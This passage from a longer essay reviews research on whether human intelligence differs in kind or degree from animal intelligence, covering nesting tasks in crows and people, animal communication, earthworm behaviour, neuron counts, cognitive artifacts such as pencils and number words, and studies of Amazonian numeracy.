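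The three-pair result combines two kinds of trial. The crows had learned two rows, each with an outer, a middle and an inner pair. In some trials, Liao and colleagues swapped pairs between the rows but kept one pair of each type. They accept that a crow could solve these by remembering positions, without any idea of nesting. In the other trials, two of the three pairs had held the same position in the learned rows, such as two inner pairs with an outer one. The crows gave center-embedded answers in 31% of these trials (266 of 863). Liao and colleagues consider this compelling evidence of nesting because it is so far above chance.

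However, a crow with a good memory for position would know where everything went except for the two pairs that had shared a position. It could touch their opening brackets in either order, and it would then have an even chance of closing them in the order that nests. So it should do about half as well on these trials as on the first sort, where the crows scored 65%, which predicts a score of about 32%. Liao and colleagues report that a simple ordinal model doesn't explain the crows' answers, so the match may be partly a coincidence. Still, the match makes the three-pair result much weaker evidence than the comparison with chance suggests.

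### Do people use a stack?

Computer programs often handle nested brackets with a stack, a memory in which the last item in is the first out, like a pile of plates. A program that has put (, [ and { on the stack takes { off first, so it closes the brackets in the right order, as } ] ). In a queue, the first item in is the first out, which is convenient for crossed rows. To produce a nested row from a queue, a program has to run through the queue to find the last item, go back to the start, run through again to find the one before it, and so on.

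Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, tested whether 100 adults used a stack (last in, first out) or a queue (first in, first out). Half learned to click on colored shapes in nested orders and half in crossed orders, and then both groups moved on to longer rows. Nested rows should be easier than crossed ones with a stack. People learned both patterns but found the crossed one easier. If people use a queue, their pauses between clicks should also get shorter as they complete a nested row, because each search covers less of the queue. The data fitted a queue and showed no sign of a stack.

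An earlier study found something similar in natural language. In certain sentences with several verbs at the end, German nests the verbs and Dutch crosses them. German speakers had more trouble understanding the German sentences than Dutch speakers had with the Dutch equivalents.

This makes it less likely that humans owe their ability to nest to a special kind of memory that other animals lack. People could still nest without it, because searching a queue repeatedly gives the right answer for a row of any length, though it takes longer.

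The study also shows that the simple rule "blue ones first, then red ones, and make the last match the first" is enough for a nested row of four items. A finite-state machine, which has no memory beyond its fixed number of states, can follow that rule. Some people may learn no more than this. In earlier experiments, adults trained on shorter nested rows didn't all extend the pattern to longer ones.

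Malassis, Dehaene and Fagot tested fourteen baboons on mirrored sequences, such as ABC followed by CBA, and on repeated ones, such as ABC followed by ABC. They concluded in *Baboons (Papio papio) Process a Context-Free but Not a Context-Sensitive Grammar* that baboons can process the mirrored pattern but not the repeated one. This counts against the view that only humans can handle nesting, though a finite-state machine can also process mirrored sequences of a fixed length.

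### Remembering what came first

The human advantage may be memory for order, which is simpler than nesting. Closing brackets in the right order requires remembering the order in which they opened, and some researchers think that only humans store such orders faithfully. They think other animals mostly remember how recently or strongly they experienced each item. People easily tell "blue, then yellow" from "yellow, then blue." Capuchin monkeys needed 820 to 2,520 trials to learn distinctions like this, and bonobos failed to learn one in 2,400 trials.

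In *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* (2025), Reindl, Seed and colleagues suggest that these tasks are hard partly because they are arbitrary. A bonobo has no reason to think the order of two colors matters. So the researchers designed a task in which the order had a visible effect. An experimenter dropped two things into an opaque tube above a box. If a balled-up paper towel went in before the food, it blocked the tube and the food stayed inside. Otherwise the tube contained no food. A chimpanzee could point to the tube or to a second box that always held a less attractive reward. In a control condition, the same sequences predicted whether there was food in an unconnected box.

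Thirteen chimpanzees took part. Five of those with the blocked tube reached the main test. None passed within the planned 300 trials, though one, Masindi, passed after 324. Only two in the control condition reached the main test, and neither finished it, so we can't tell whether the visible cause helped the chimpanzees. It did help people, and children without it struggled with the task until they were 10 or 11.

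One chimpanzee that succeeded after the planned limit is weak evidence that chimpanzees remember order well. The children's results are more informative, as they were with relational matching. A seven-year-old who fails this task can still tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog," so an animal that fails it may also have a memory for order. Macaques have also learned to touch eight arbitrary pictures in a fixed order. When an experimenter showed them only two pictures from the middle of a list, they touched the earlier one first. The macaques needed a great deal of training, but their choices are hard to explain if they had no usable memory of the order.

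### Calls that change each other's meaning

Wild animals might combine signals in ways that laboratory tasks don't bring out. Human language is compositional, which means that the meaning of a phrase depends on its words and how they are put together. In 2025 Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend reported in *Science* that bonobo calls are compositional too. They recorded 735 calls and pairs of calls from 30 wild bonobos and noted up to 336 features of the circumstances of each. They then used a statistical method to map the calls, placing those made in similar circumstances close together. If a pair's position couldn't be predicted from its two calls, they took this as evidence that one call modified the other. For example, they interpreted a high hoot as "pay attention to me" and a low hoot as "I am excited," but the two together as a sign of distress.

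Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, ran the same analysis on 10,000 sets of random data, in which the calls had no connection to the circumstances. It produced at least one significant result in 34.5% of the sets, compared with an expected rate of about 5%. When they left gaps wherever the real data had missing values, this rose to 84.3%. They also tested the real data by shuffling the names of the calls thousands of times. About 26% of the shuffled versions separated the types of call at least as well as the real names did (p = 0.26), so the separation could easily be due to chance.

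This is a serious problem for the bonobo result, but it is not good evidence that the calls have no structure. The shuffling test measures whether different calls and pairs go with different circumstances at all. Bonobos presumably don't use all their calls interchangeably, so a test that finds no difference may just be too weak to detect real differences among hundreds of mostly irrelevant features.

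Better statistics might not have been enough to show that the bonobos' calls are compositional. Klinedinst (2025) explains in *Compositionality in human and animal communication* that the best evidence of compositional meaning is a listener understanding a new combination. Someone who knows "bad dancer" and "mopper" but has never heard "bad mopper" will understand it immediately, and can't have memorized it. Klinedinst points out that the bonobo study identified four combinations but no general rule for working out the meaning of the whole from its parts. The bonobos may have learned each combination as a unit, as people learn idioms.

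A small bird called the Japanese tit has come closer to passing this test. It gives one call to warn of danger, another to attract other tits, and both together to gather a group that will harass a predator. Researchers replaced the second call with the equivalent call of another species, the willow tit, and Japanese tits responded to the new combination much as they did to their own. Klinedinst worries that they may recognize such calls by sound without learning them. European great tits, for example, respond to the mobbing calls of American chickadees, which they never meet. In another experiment, Japanese tits responded when both calls came from one loudspeaker but not when the calls came from two loudspeakers about ten meters apart, which suggests that they treat the two calls as one message. Even so, a message made of two calls isn't a nested structure, because neither call contains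 a smaller combination.

Reboul, Claidière and colleagues (2025), in *Testing semantic compositionality in baboons (Papio papio) through relearning and generalization*, tested 23 baboons in the laboratory for rule-based combination. Each baboon saw a colored letter or number and had to choose another that matched it. A bar above the first item meant "match the shape," and four small pentagons around it meant "match the color." A baboon that understood these signs could apply them to colors and shapes it had never seen.

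The baboons failed the task. They seemed to memorize the right response to each combination of sign and item, and to prefer anything new. When the wrong answer had a new color or shape, they scored about 30%, much worse than chance. They also failed two simpler versions of the task. In a fourth experiment, baboons learned the responses to new items faster when the rule stayed the same than when it was reversed, so they had kept something from their earlier training. Reboul and colleagues couldn't decide between four explanations for the failures, including too little training.

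### Two birds and unlimited nesting

The bracket experiments tested only two crows, but a single crow that produces center-embedded rows is enough to refute the claim that no animal can. Liao and colleagues describe their result as a "proof of existence." It leaves open how many other crows could do the same.

The depth of the nesting matters more than the doubts about position. Even if the crows understood how three pairs fit together, a finite-state machine with enough states could also produce three nested pairs, and training an animal on four or five pairs would leave the same doubt.

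A better test would train crows on two and three pairs and then give them four. Liao and colleagues decided against this because even children struggle to extend a pattern to greater depths, and because longer rows put a much heavier load on memory. These reasons are fair, but without that test the experiment can't show that the crows' ability goes beyond the depth they trained on.

We should apply the same standard to people. Human sentences rarely nest clauses in the middle more than two deep, and people soon lose track of deeper nesting. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky say that our grammar allows unlimited nesting but memory limits how much we can manage. Palazzolo (2025), in *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*, objects that these linguists don't make the same allowance for animals, and so compare what people could do in principle with what animals do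 in practice. Memory does seem to matter in the bracket task, since children who could repeat longer lists of digits tended to give more center-embedded answers, while age made almost no difference.

Palazzolo also thinks animals may have limited nesting in their ordinary behavior. When chimpanzees fish for termites, they skip making a hole if there already is one, and they can stop to fix a tool and then carry on. This suggests they keep the larger goal in mind while they work on a smaller one within it. A simpler possibility is that they respond at each moment to what they see, such as an open hole or a bent stick.

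Chomsky and his colleague Robert Berwick argue that no series of small steps can lead from limited to unlimited nesting. But children seem to make a similar transition with numbers. They learn what "one" means, then "two" some months later, then "three" and "four," and only after that understand how counting continues. If this is right, an unlimited ability can appear once a limited one has grown far enough, which would be a threshold change. Crows that can nest three pairs might be well short of the threshold, or might never reach it.

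The best evidence that human nesting has no fixed limit comes from people using pencil and paper, not from speech. Animals in the bracket task have not had comparable help and must remember which brackets they have already touched and in what order. An experimenter could move each bracket into a visible row as the crow pecked it, letting the crow look back at what was still open. If crows trained on two and three pairs could then close four, five and six, memory for fixed positions wouldn't explain their success.

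## Worms, apes and human brains

Worms are much lower on the supposed scale than crows and monkeys. Charles Darwin watched earthworms for years and came to think that they have a little intelligence, though people who compare us with worms usually assume they have none worth mentioning.

### Leaves and paper triangles

At night, earthworms pull leaves into their burrows, which closes the opening and gives them food. A person plugging a narrow hole with leaves would put them in pointed end first. Darwin, in *The Formation of Vegetable Mould* (1881), asked whether worms do the same. He pulled 227 withered leaves out of burrows and found that worms had drawn in 181 by the tip, 26 by the middle and 20 by the base.

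The worms might simply have had a habit of pulling leaves in by the tip, so Darwin looked for leaves that would be easier to pull in by the stalk. Rhododendron leaves often curl up near the stalk as they dry. One of his sons judged that 65% of the fallen rhododendron leaves in his garden would go into a burrow more easily stalk first, and found that worms had pulled in 66% of the leaves they took that way.

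Darwin also rubbed long, thin triangles of writing paper with fat, so that dew wouldn't make them limp, and scattered them near burrows. Worms drew in 303 of them, 62% by the third nearest the point, 15% by the middle third and 23% by the third nearest the base. Worms that grabbed the paper at random should have favored the third nearest the base, which has five times the area of the third nearest the point.

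Darwin then ruled out other explanations. The pattern was too regular for chance. He found a special instinct incredible, because the worms' ancestors had never met foreign shrubs or paper. Trial and error would have left marks, because a triangle dragged in by the base stays creased and dirty. Of the 89 triangles he examined that had gone in by the point, only 7 had creased bases. He concluded that worms get a rough idea of an object's shape by touch and then act "in nearly the same manner as would a man under similar circumstances."

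One of Darwin's own tests suggested the opposite. Pine needles grow in pairs joined at the base, and worms almost always pull them into their burrows by the base, the only end that works. When Darwin glued or tied the tips together, either end would have worked, but the worms still pulled in 85% of 271 pairs by the base. He accepted that something about the base other than its shape must attract them.

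*Darwin's Worms* (Natural History, 1958) describes simpler explanations that later biologists found. In 1904 Elise Hanel cut lime leaves so that the tip was broad and the base narrow, and worms still pulled most of them in by the tip. In 1913 Hermann Jordan watched worms at work outdoors by the light of an oil lamp, which neither Hanel nor Darwin had done. A worm would stretch out of its burrow, swing its front end around, seize the first thing it touched and pull. Usually the leaf jammed across the hole. The worm then either gave up or kept letting go and taking hold somewhere else until it happened to grab the leaf near the tip. In 1925 Otto Mangold coated bundles of odorless pine needles with ground-up leaf at one end and ground-up stalk at the other. Worms pulled in only one of about twenty bundles by the stalk end.

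So a worm could get Darwin's results with leaves without any idea of shape, by avoiding the taste of stalks and trying again whenever a leaf got stuck. That method doesn't fully explain the paper triangles, which had no stalk to taste and mostly had clean bases. But when Darwin checked that creases and dirt stay on the paper, he used only triangles that worms had already drawn in by or near the base. A brief tug on a jammed triangle may not leave any marks.

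*With Darwin, earthworms turn intelligent and become human friends* (Brown, Feller and colleagues, 2003) argues that Darwin exaggerated the worms' intelligence and that instinct explains most of their behavior. It also describes a better test, which the naturalist George Romanes suggested as soon as Darwin's book came out. In this test, an experimenter gives one worm a long series of triangles and checks whether it takes them by the point more and more often.

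Researchers later tested worms in mazes instead. In 1912 Robert Yerkes put worms in a T-shaped passage with a burrow down one arm and sandpaper followed by an electric shock down the other. *Natural History* reports that they learned to avoid the shock after about a hundred trials. However, *Escape and avoidance learning in the earthworm Eisenia hortensis* points out that Yerkes's paper is about a single worm and calls its evidence of learning "far from compelling." Brown and colleagues add that worms in such mazes may follow trails of slime and that some of the studies lacked controls, but they still think some earthworms probably learn.

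### What a roundworm does with 302 neurons

The simplest well-understood nervous system belongs to *C. elegans*, a transparent roundworm about a millimeter long. Its usual form has 302 neurons, and biologists had mapped nearly all the connections between them by 1986.

This worm can learn. If someone taps its dish, it backs away, but it reacts less and less as the taps continue, which psychologists call habituation. It can also learn to associate a taste or smell with food or hunger, and to avoid the smell of bacteria that have made it ill.

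*Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) lists more demanding forms of learning that researchers have reported in worms. One is blocking, in which an animal ignores a new signal because an old one already predicts the same thing. Another is recalling through one sense what it learned through another. But the list covers worms in general, many of which have far more neurons than *C. elegans*, so it doesn't establish that *C. elegans* can do all of this. Nobody has shown that *C. elegans* can learn anything like the same-different rule that pigeons and baboons have learned.

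People also habituate and learn by association, so in those capacities we differ from worms only in degree. But the two species are still far apart. A roundworm could not learn to multiply with a pencil, and neither could an ant or many of the other animals between worms and people.

### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a quick way to count the neurons in a large brain. Her team turns brain tissue into a soup of loose cell nuclei, stains those from neurons and counts them in small samples. The figures below for chimpanzees and humans come from her work with Jon Kaas (2011) and with Frederico Azevedo and colleagues (2009). John White and colleagues (1986) mapped the roundworm's nervous system, Witthöft (1967) counted the honeybee's neurons, and Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) counted the raven's.

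| Animal | Neurons | How researchers got the number |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Mapped the whole nervous system |
| Honeybee | just under 1 million | Counted in the brain |
| Raven | about 2.2 billion | Counted in the brain |
| Chimpanzee | about 28 billion | Estimated from the size of the brain |
| Human | about 86 billion | Counted in the brains of four men |

The number of neurons increases with brain size at different rates in rodents and primates. Before these counts, many people assumed the rate was the same in all species. In rodents, neurons get bigger as brains do, so a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about 35 times as much. A rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain of roughly 35 kilograms. In primates, a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs only about ten times as much. By this rule, a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms should have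 about 93 billion neurons. Human brains of that size have about 86 billion, which is close to the prediction.

This is good evidence of continuity in how primate brains are built. Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, reviews other findings that support this. The human cortex has the same layers as that of other apes, with the same types of cell in similar proportions. Areas that people use for language exist in other primates too. Biologists once thought that von Economo neurons, a large and unusual type, might be unique to humans, but then found them in other mammals. Rosehip neurons might be uniquely human, but so far researchers have only compared humans with mice.

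The human brain is unusually large for our body size, exceeding the general trend among mammals by more than any other species' brain does. Our cortex has about twice as many neurons as that of other great apes, or roughly 8 billion more. Lancaster also reports that human neurons are longer and more branched than a chimpanzee's, with more connections.

### Could more capacity be enough?

If human brains are mostly bigger versions of ape brains, human minds may just be ape minds with more of everything. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) make the best case for this in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*. Information capacity is their term for how much information a mind can store, and pass between its parts, in a given time. They think a general increase in it is enough to explain language, mathematics, complex tools and the rest of what makes humans unusual.

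One argument for their view is that humans are better even at tasks that need no special ability, such as learning simple rules and remembering pictures. This would be surprising if humans differed from other animals only in being able to reason about relations between relations, which Penn and colleagues believe no other animal can do. In one experiment, subjects had to find food under whichever of three objects was the odd one out. Children aged three to five took about 203 trials to get 90% right, while chimpanzees took 2,208 and monkeys took 3,508. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. People have also memorized 2,500 pictures in about five hours, whereas baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000.

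Trial counts can mislead. As Macphail would have objected, an animal may learn slowly because it is bored or can't see well. But it would be strange if such problems always favored humans by so much.

Cantlon and Piantadosi use the sequence ABAB to explain how more capacity could produce new abilities. The pair AB doesn't repeat until the fourth letter, so a mind that can hold only three items would never notice the repetition. They also used a computer model that searches for the shortest rule to produce a given sequence. For very short sequences, no rule is shorter than the sequence itself, so a learner can do no better than memorize it. Shorter rules began to appear once the model could handle more than four or five items.

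The same limit may affect analogies, which compare one pair of things with another, and nested brackets, which need at least two pairs. If so, a whole class of patterns would come within reach at four items, a threshold change much like the one Halford's slots could produce. Cantlon and Piantadosi write that "differences in degree yield differences in kind," so their account explains the gap between humans and other animals rather than denying it.

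A comparison between a bonobo and a child supports them. Researchers taught both to communicate with a keyboard of symbols from the age of three months, and tested them for nine months when they were about two. The child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words), while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than it produced. It could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water," which requires attention to word order. Yet it had trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly," which is grammatically simple but has more things to remember. We would expect this if the bonobo was limited by memory rather than grammar.

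### Problems with the capacity account

The claim about ABAB is a little too strong. An animal with memory for only two letters could learn that B follows A and A follows B, and so predict ABABAB perfectly. It wouldn't know that a unit was repeating, but an experimenter might find it hard to tell.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also rely on a theorem about Turing machines with limited memory. If a machine's memory grows extremely slowly as its inputs get longer, the machine can do no more than a finite-state machine, so it can't check brackets that may be nested to any depth. With slightly faster growth it can do more, which they describe as a small increase in memory leading to a new kind of ability. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't separate apes from people. A human brain doesn't grow when someone reads a longer row of brackets, so the theorem puts a person without paper in the same class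 as a macaque.

It is also unclear that apes are limited to fewer than four items. After a year of practice, chimpanzees that saw five numerals flash on a screen could touch their locations in order about as well as people could. With six numerals, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 80% for people. If holding four items were enough, those chimpanzees should be able to learn analogies and nested brackets easily. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that remembering a flash of numerals is much easier than comparing four things and finding a rule. This is reasonable, but it makes capacity harder to determine. They say in one passage that children can handle relations among four items between the ages of three and five, and in another that children can do so at eleven. They acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure directly. Until someone can measure it separately from the abilities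 it is supposed to explain, almost any failure could be attributed to a lack of capacity.

The biology raises a similar problem. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the success of crows to the density of their neurons, which is similar to that in monkeys. This might explain why a raven with 2 billion neurons can compete with apes that have more than ten times as many. But Lancaster says that the human brain has a neuron density typical of primates and stands out for its total number of neurons. The account therefore needs an explanation of how density and number combine, since crows' success seems to come from the first and ours from the second.

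An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. Its cerebral cortex has only about 5.6 billion, compared with our 16 billion. Long-finned pilot whales, however, appear to have more neurons than humans even in the neocortex, the part of the cortex we use for most of our thinking. Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the whales have about 37 billion there.

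*Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* credits elephants, whales and dolphins, and some birds with abilities much like those of apes, but not with anything like ours. If only the number of cortical neurons mattered, pilot whales should have greater abilities than these. They have built nothing, but they have no hands and live in the sea, so we can't infer much from that. Nobody has tested them on nested brackets either. Their neurons might also be slower or less connected than ours. Pilot whales are therefore a serious problem for explaining intelligence by neuron count alone, but not yet for explaining it by information capacity.

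### Changes in wiring

Barron and colleagues think that what matters most is how information moves through a nervous system. They propose five major changes:

1. **Nerve nets.** Neurons coordinate a body without any brain, as in a hydra or a jellyfish.
2. **Central brains.** A brain combines information from several senses and controls the whole body. In roundworms and flatworms, signals mostly run one way, from the senses to the muscles.
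3. **Feedback.** The output of one stage returns to earlier stages, as it does throughout an insect's brain.
4. **Parallel feedback systems.** Several systems with their own feedback work on the same information at the same time. Vertebrates have brains like this, and so do octopuses and their relatives.
5. **Reflection.** The brain can represent its own flow of information and change it to suit the task. They find this only in humans.

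The third change shows why wiring could matter as much as the number of neurons. If signals ran only from the senses to the muscles, they would leave no trace once the animal had responded, unless they altered the connections. With feedback, a signal can keep circulating after its cause has disappeared, so the animal can connect events that happen at different times. This looks like a difference in kind, though not a perfectly sharp one, because even *C. elegans* has some feedback connections.

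These changes don't require a sudden leap in intelligence. Barron and colleagues suggest that feedback first evolved because it saved energy, since a brain that reuses neurons needs fewer of them. An animal with the new wiring might have been no cleverer than its parents, but its descendants could evolve abilities that had been out of reach. The changes also don't rank animals by intelligence. In a popular version of their paper for The Conversation, the researchers point out that a bee can learn to navigate for kilometers around its hive after less than 20 minutes of flying.

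If Barron and colleagues are right, several gaps separate us from worms, most of which also separate other animals from worms. Only reflection would separate us from chimpanzees, and it is the least well supported of the five. We can see the other four in the layout of nervous systems, but they describe reflection mainly by what it allows people to do. They think it depends especially on the frontal lobes, but don't identify a circuit that people have and chimpanzees lack. They also leave open whether reflection made language possible or the other way around. Their idea of reflection is at least precise enough to build, since an ordinary computer has it in their sense when it stores its program in memory and can change it.

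### Changes in development

Alternatively, something may have happened in human development that happened in no other ape. The cortex forms its neurons over roughly 112 days before birth. To have 8 billion more than other great apes, a human fetus has to produce almost 3 million extra neurons an hour. Lancaster thinks this is probably because humans have more of the cells that produce neurons and produce neurons for longer.

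Some of the genetic causes seem to be specific to humans. In 2018 two research teams described NOTCH2NL, a group of genes that work in humans but not in other living apes. These genes keep the cells that produce neurons dividing for longer before they turn into neurons. Having working genes that other apes lack is a clear difference, but these genes produce more neurons of the usual types. So a discovery about human genes can support the view that human intelligence differs by degree just as well as the view that it differs by distinct steps.

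### Was human intelligence a freak event?

Some scientists think human intelligence needs a special explanation because it was so unlikely to evolve. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligent observers could appear only after one or more "hard steps," each so unlikely that it would not usually happen within the lifetime of a planet's star. He suggested that one of these steps might have been a final breakthrough in the evolution of the brain.

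In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues compared eight lists of hard steps, all of which include the origin of *Homo sapiens*. They argue that there may be no hard steps at all. An ability that seems to have evolved only once may also have evolved in groups that later died out, or the first species to acquire it may have prevented others from doing so. Neanderthals were probably intelligent in much the same way as we are, and our ancestors may have helped drive them to extinction, though researchers disagree about that.

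Mills and colleagues also quote a review by Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke, which found no higher mental ability in humans "without any precursors" in other animals. Having precursors is a weak standard for continuity. A turnstile with two states is in some sense a precursor of a universal machine, but the universal machine can do things the turnstile couldn't do however many states we added.

How likely a trait was to evolve also doesn't determine how different it makes an animal. Powered flight evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, so it can't be extremely improbable, but it still gives bats an ability that mice lack. If Mills and colleagues are right, our ancestors needn't have been astonishingly lucky, but we might still differ from chimpanzees in kind.

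### Gradual brains and sudden abilities

*The prefrontal cortex* describes the function of the front of the brain as a continuum between monkeys and humans, despite a striking difference in what the two achieve. In rhesus monkeys, working memory seems to occupy most of the side of the prefrontal cortex. In humans, it has shifted towards the back of that region, which may have left room further forward for more abstract thought.

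Even a complete record of gradual changes like this would not show that ability changed gradually, since water that is heated steadily still starts to boil abruptly. Anatomists can show that our brains evolved from ape brains by ordinary steps, but to find out whether one of those steps brought a new ability, we have to look at what animals and people can do.

Ability can also change enormously while brains stay much the same. According to *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, people in Central Europe were already making sequences of signs with about as much information capacity as the earliest proto-cuneiform, a forerunner of writing that appeared in Mesopotamia roughly 35,000 years later. The people who made these signs had brains about as large as ours, and presumably could have learned long division if there had been anyone to teach them.

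## Pencils, writing and culture

Some of what separates a modern person from a chimpanzee is in pencils, number words, schools and libraries rather than in the person's head. Most animals in experiments have none of these. If such equipment explains most of the gap between humans and other animals, then whether a machine could be far above us also depends on what equipment we are allowed to use in the comparison.

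### What a pencil does

In 1991 the cognitive scientist Donald Norman defined a cognitive artifact as a device "designed to maintain, display, or operate upon information" that represents something. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes this definition and gives maps and multiplication tables as examples. A tally, a computer, and a pencil with paper also qualify.

Someone who multiplies 47 by 86 on paper goes through these steps:

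1. 6 × 7 is 42. Write 2 and carry 4.
2. 6 × 4 is 24, and the carried 4 makes 28. The first row is 282.
3. The 8 in 86 stands for 80, so start the second row with a 0 on the right. 8 × 7 is 56. Write 6 and carry 5.
4. 8 × 4 is 32, and the carried 5 makes 37. The second row is 3760.
5. Add the two rows, column by column, to get 4042.

Each multiplication uses one fact from the times table and at most one carried digit. The method is the same without paper, but the person has to remember 282 while working out 3760, then remember both while adding them. Many people forget one of the numbers. Some people can do it with practice, so for numbers this small the pencil only makes the task easier. Hardly anyone can multiply ten-digit numbers without one.

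An artifact can also change the kind of task a person faces. Norman, in *The Power of Representation*, describes a game in which two players take turns choosing a number from 1 to 9. Each number can be chosen only once, and the first player with three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Suppose your opponent has 8, 4 and 5, and you have 2 and 3. Most people need a while to find the right move. But you can write the numbers in a square, with 4, 3, 8 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 2, 7, 6 at the bottom, so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. The game is now tic-tac-toe, and you can see at a glance that you have to take the 6.

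The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins concluded that artifacts like these don't amplify our abilities. A shopping list, for example, lets the shopper read instead of remembering, but it doesn't improve anyone's memory. In the same way, the pencil replaces one hard task with a series of easy ones. This works very well for multiplication but, as with Turing's clerk, may not work for understanding a theory.

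The notation matters as much as the pencil. Norman points out that adding is easier with Roman numerals than with ours, because it only requires combining the symbols, sorting them and simplifying. But multiplying CCCVI by CCXXXVIII is very hard, while a schoolchild can multiply 306 by 238. The child relies on a notation that took a long time to develop and that the child almost certainly could not have invented.

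Norman thinks that people greatly overrate the unaided mind, and that societies without writing have not developed advanced mathematics or science because they can't. He may be right, but writing usually came with cities, taxes and schools, so it's hard to say how much writing itself contributed. He accepts that a mind could in principle make the same discoveries without any artifacts, but thinks that in practice it would lose track.

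### Whether the pencil is part of the mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that some of these aids are literally part of the mind. In their best-known example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. We would say Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

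Clark and Chalmers set conditions for counting written information as a person's belief, so that nobody counts as believing everything in the nearest library. In Otto's case, he nearly always consults his notebook when it is relevant, can do so easily, and automatically trusts what he reads there. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this last condition was necessary.

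Clark and Chalmers also use the example of the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Imagining a shape turned by 90 degrees takes about a second. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often turn a shape on the screen just to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if the same thing happened inside the skull, we would call it thinking.

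Adams and Aizawa open their reply, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, with a joke that a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was "coupled to the mathematician." Their main objection is that an object connected to something isn't necessarily part of it. A nerve that makes a muscle contract is closely connected to the muscle but isn't part of it. They also argue that written words, unlike thoughts, have their meanings only because people agreed on them. They add that devices such as DVD players and digital cameras process information very differently from brains and from one another. Adams and Aizawa concede that psychologists have no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive, which makes it hard for either side to win the argument.

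We can compare people with animals without settling whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind, because either way he gets to the museum with it and wouldn't without it. The question matters more for superintelligence. If a notebook that someone always carries and trusts is part of that person's mind, an AI that someone always carries and trusts might be too. A superintelligence would then be an extension of its user, and it would make little sense to ask how far above the user it was.

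The psychologist Merlin Donald's *Précis of Origins of the modern mind* describes three major transitions in human thinking over the past two million years, each of which produced a new way of representing the world and a new form of culture. The third was the use of symbolic records outside the brain. Donald argued in *Origins of the Modern Mind* that biology was the main cause of the first two transitions and technology the main cause of the third. If so, people began to think in a new way while their brains stayed much the same, and we can't measure the distance between humans and apes by comparing brains alone.

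### People without number words

A few languages have very few number words, so their speakers show what people can do without an artifact that most of us learn before school. The Pirahã, who hunt and gather in the Brazilian Amazon, apparently have no word for any exact number, even one. In *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Frank, Everett and colleagues showed Pirahã adults spools of thread and asked how many there were. When the researchers started with one spool and added more, everyone used the word *hói* for one spool and other words for larger numbers. When they started with ten and took spools away, people used *hói* for as many as six, so the word seems to mean something like "few."

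Frank and colleagues then asked fourteen adults to lay out as many balloons as there were spools. The task had five versions. The spools could be in an evenly spaced line parallel to the balloons, a line broken into small groups, or a line at right angles to the balloons. In the fourth version, the experimenter hid the line before the person answered, and in the fifth, dropped the spools one at a time into a cup the person couldn't see into. Only nine of the fourteen did the last version.

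In a follow-up, *Language as a Cognitive Technology* (2008), Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson had 20 English speakers in Boston do the same tasks while repeating a radio news broadcast aloud as they heard it. This made it almost impossible for them to count.

| Position of the spools | Pirahã, correct | English speakers who couldn't count, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced line | 96% (54 of 56) | 94% |
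| Line broken into groups | 89% (50 of 56) | 96% |
| Line at right angles | 43% (24 of 56) | 78% |
| Hidden line | 43% (24 of 56) | 82% |
| Dropped into a cup | 33% (12 of 36) | 47% |

The Pirahã did very well when they could put one balloon next to each spool, so they apparently understood that one more or one fewer would be wrong. They did badly when they had to carry the number from one place or moment to another. The English speakers made no errors when they could count, but when they couldn't, they found the same versions of the task hardest. Number words therefore seem to keep a quantity fixed while attention is elsewhere, as the pencil does for 282.

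This conclusion needs some caution. Repeating a broadcast is distracting in general, and people in Boston differ from the Pirahã in many ways besides number words. The result for the easiest version is also in dispute. In 2004 Peter Gordon reported that Pirahã adults made errors even on that version, though he used batteries on an uneven surface, and they may have rolled. In 2012 Caleb Everett and Keren Madora found errors in another Pirahã village, and pointed out that Madora had earlier taught some invented number words in the village where Frank's team worked. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* reviews three of the Pirahã studies and treats them as a clear case of language helping people recognize exact quantities above three.

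The Munduruku, also in the Brazilian Amazon, have number words up to five, but use most of them loosely. Pica, Lemer and colleagues tested 55 Munduruku people for *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group* (2004) and found that they used the word for five, which can also mean "a handful," for anything from five to nine dots. When they saw two clouds of 20 to 80 dots, they could usually point to the one with more dots. They could also watch two clouds disappear into a can and judge whether the total was larger than a third cloud, as precisely as French adults could.

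In the exact subtraction task, participants saw up to eight dots go into a can and some come out, and had to say how many were left. The answer was never more than two. The French adults were almost as good with large starting numbers as with small ones, but the Munduruku got rapidly worse as the starting number increased. Pica and colleagues conclude that people share a sense of approximate number, and that exact arithmetic beyond four or five depends on a counting system.

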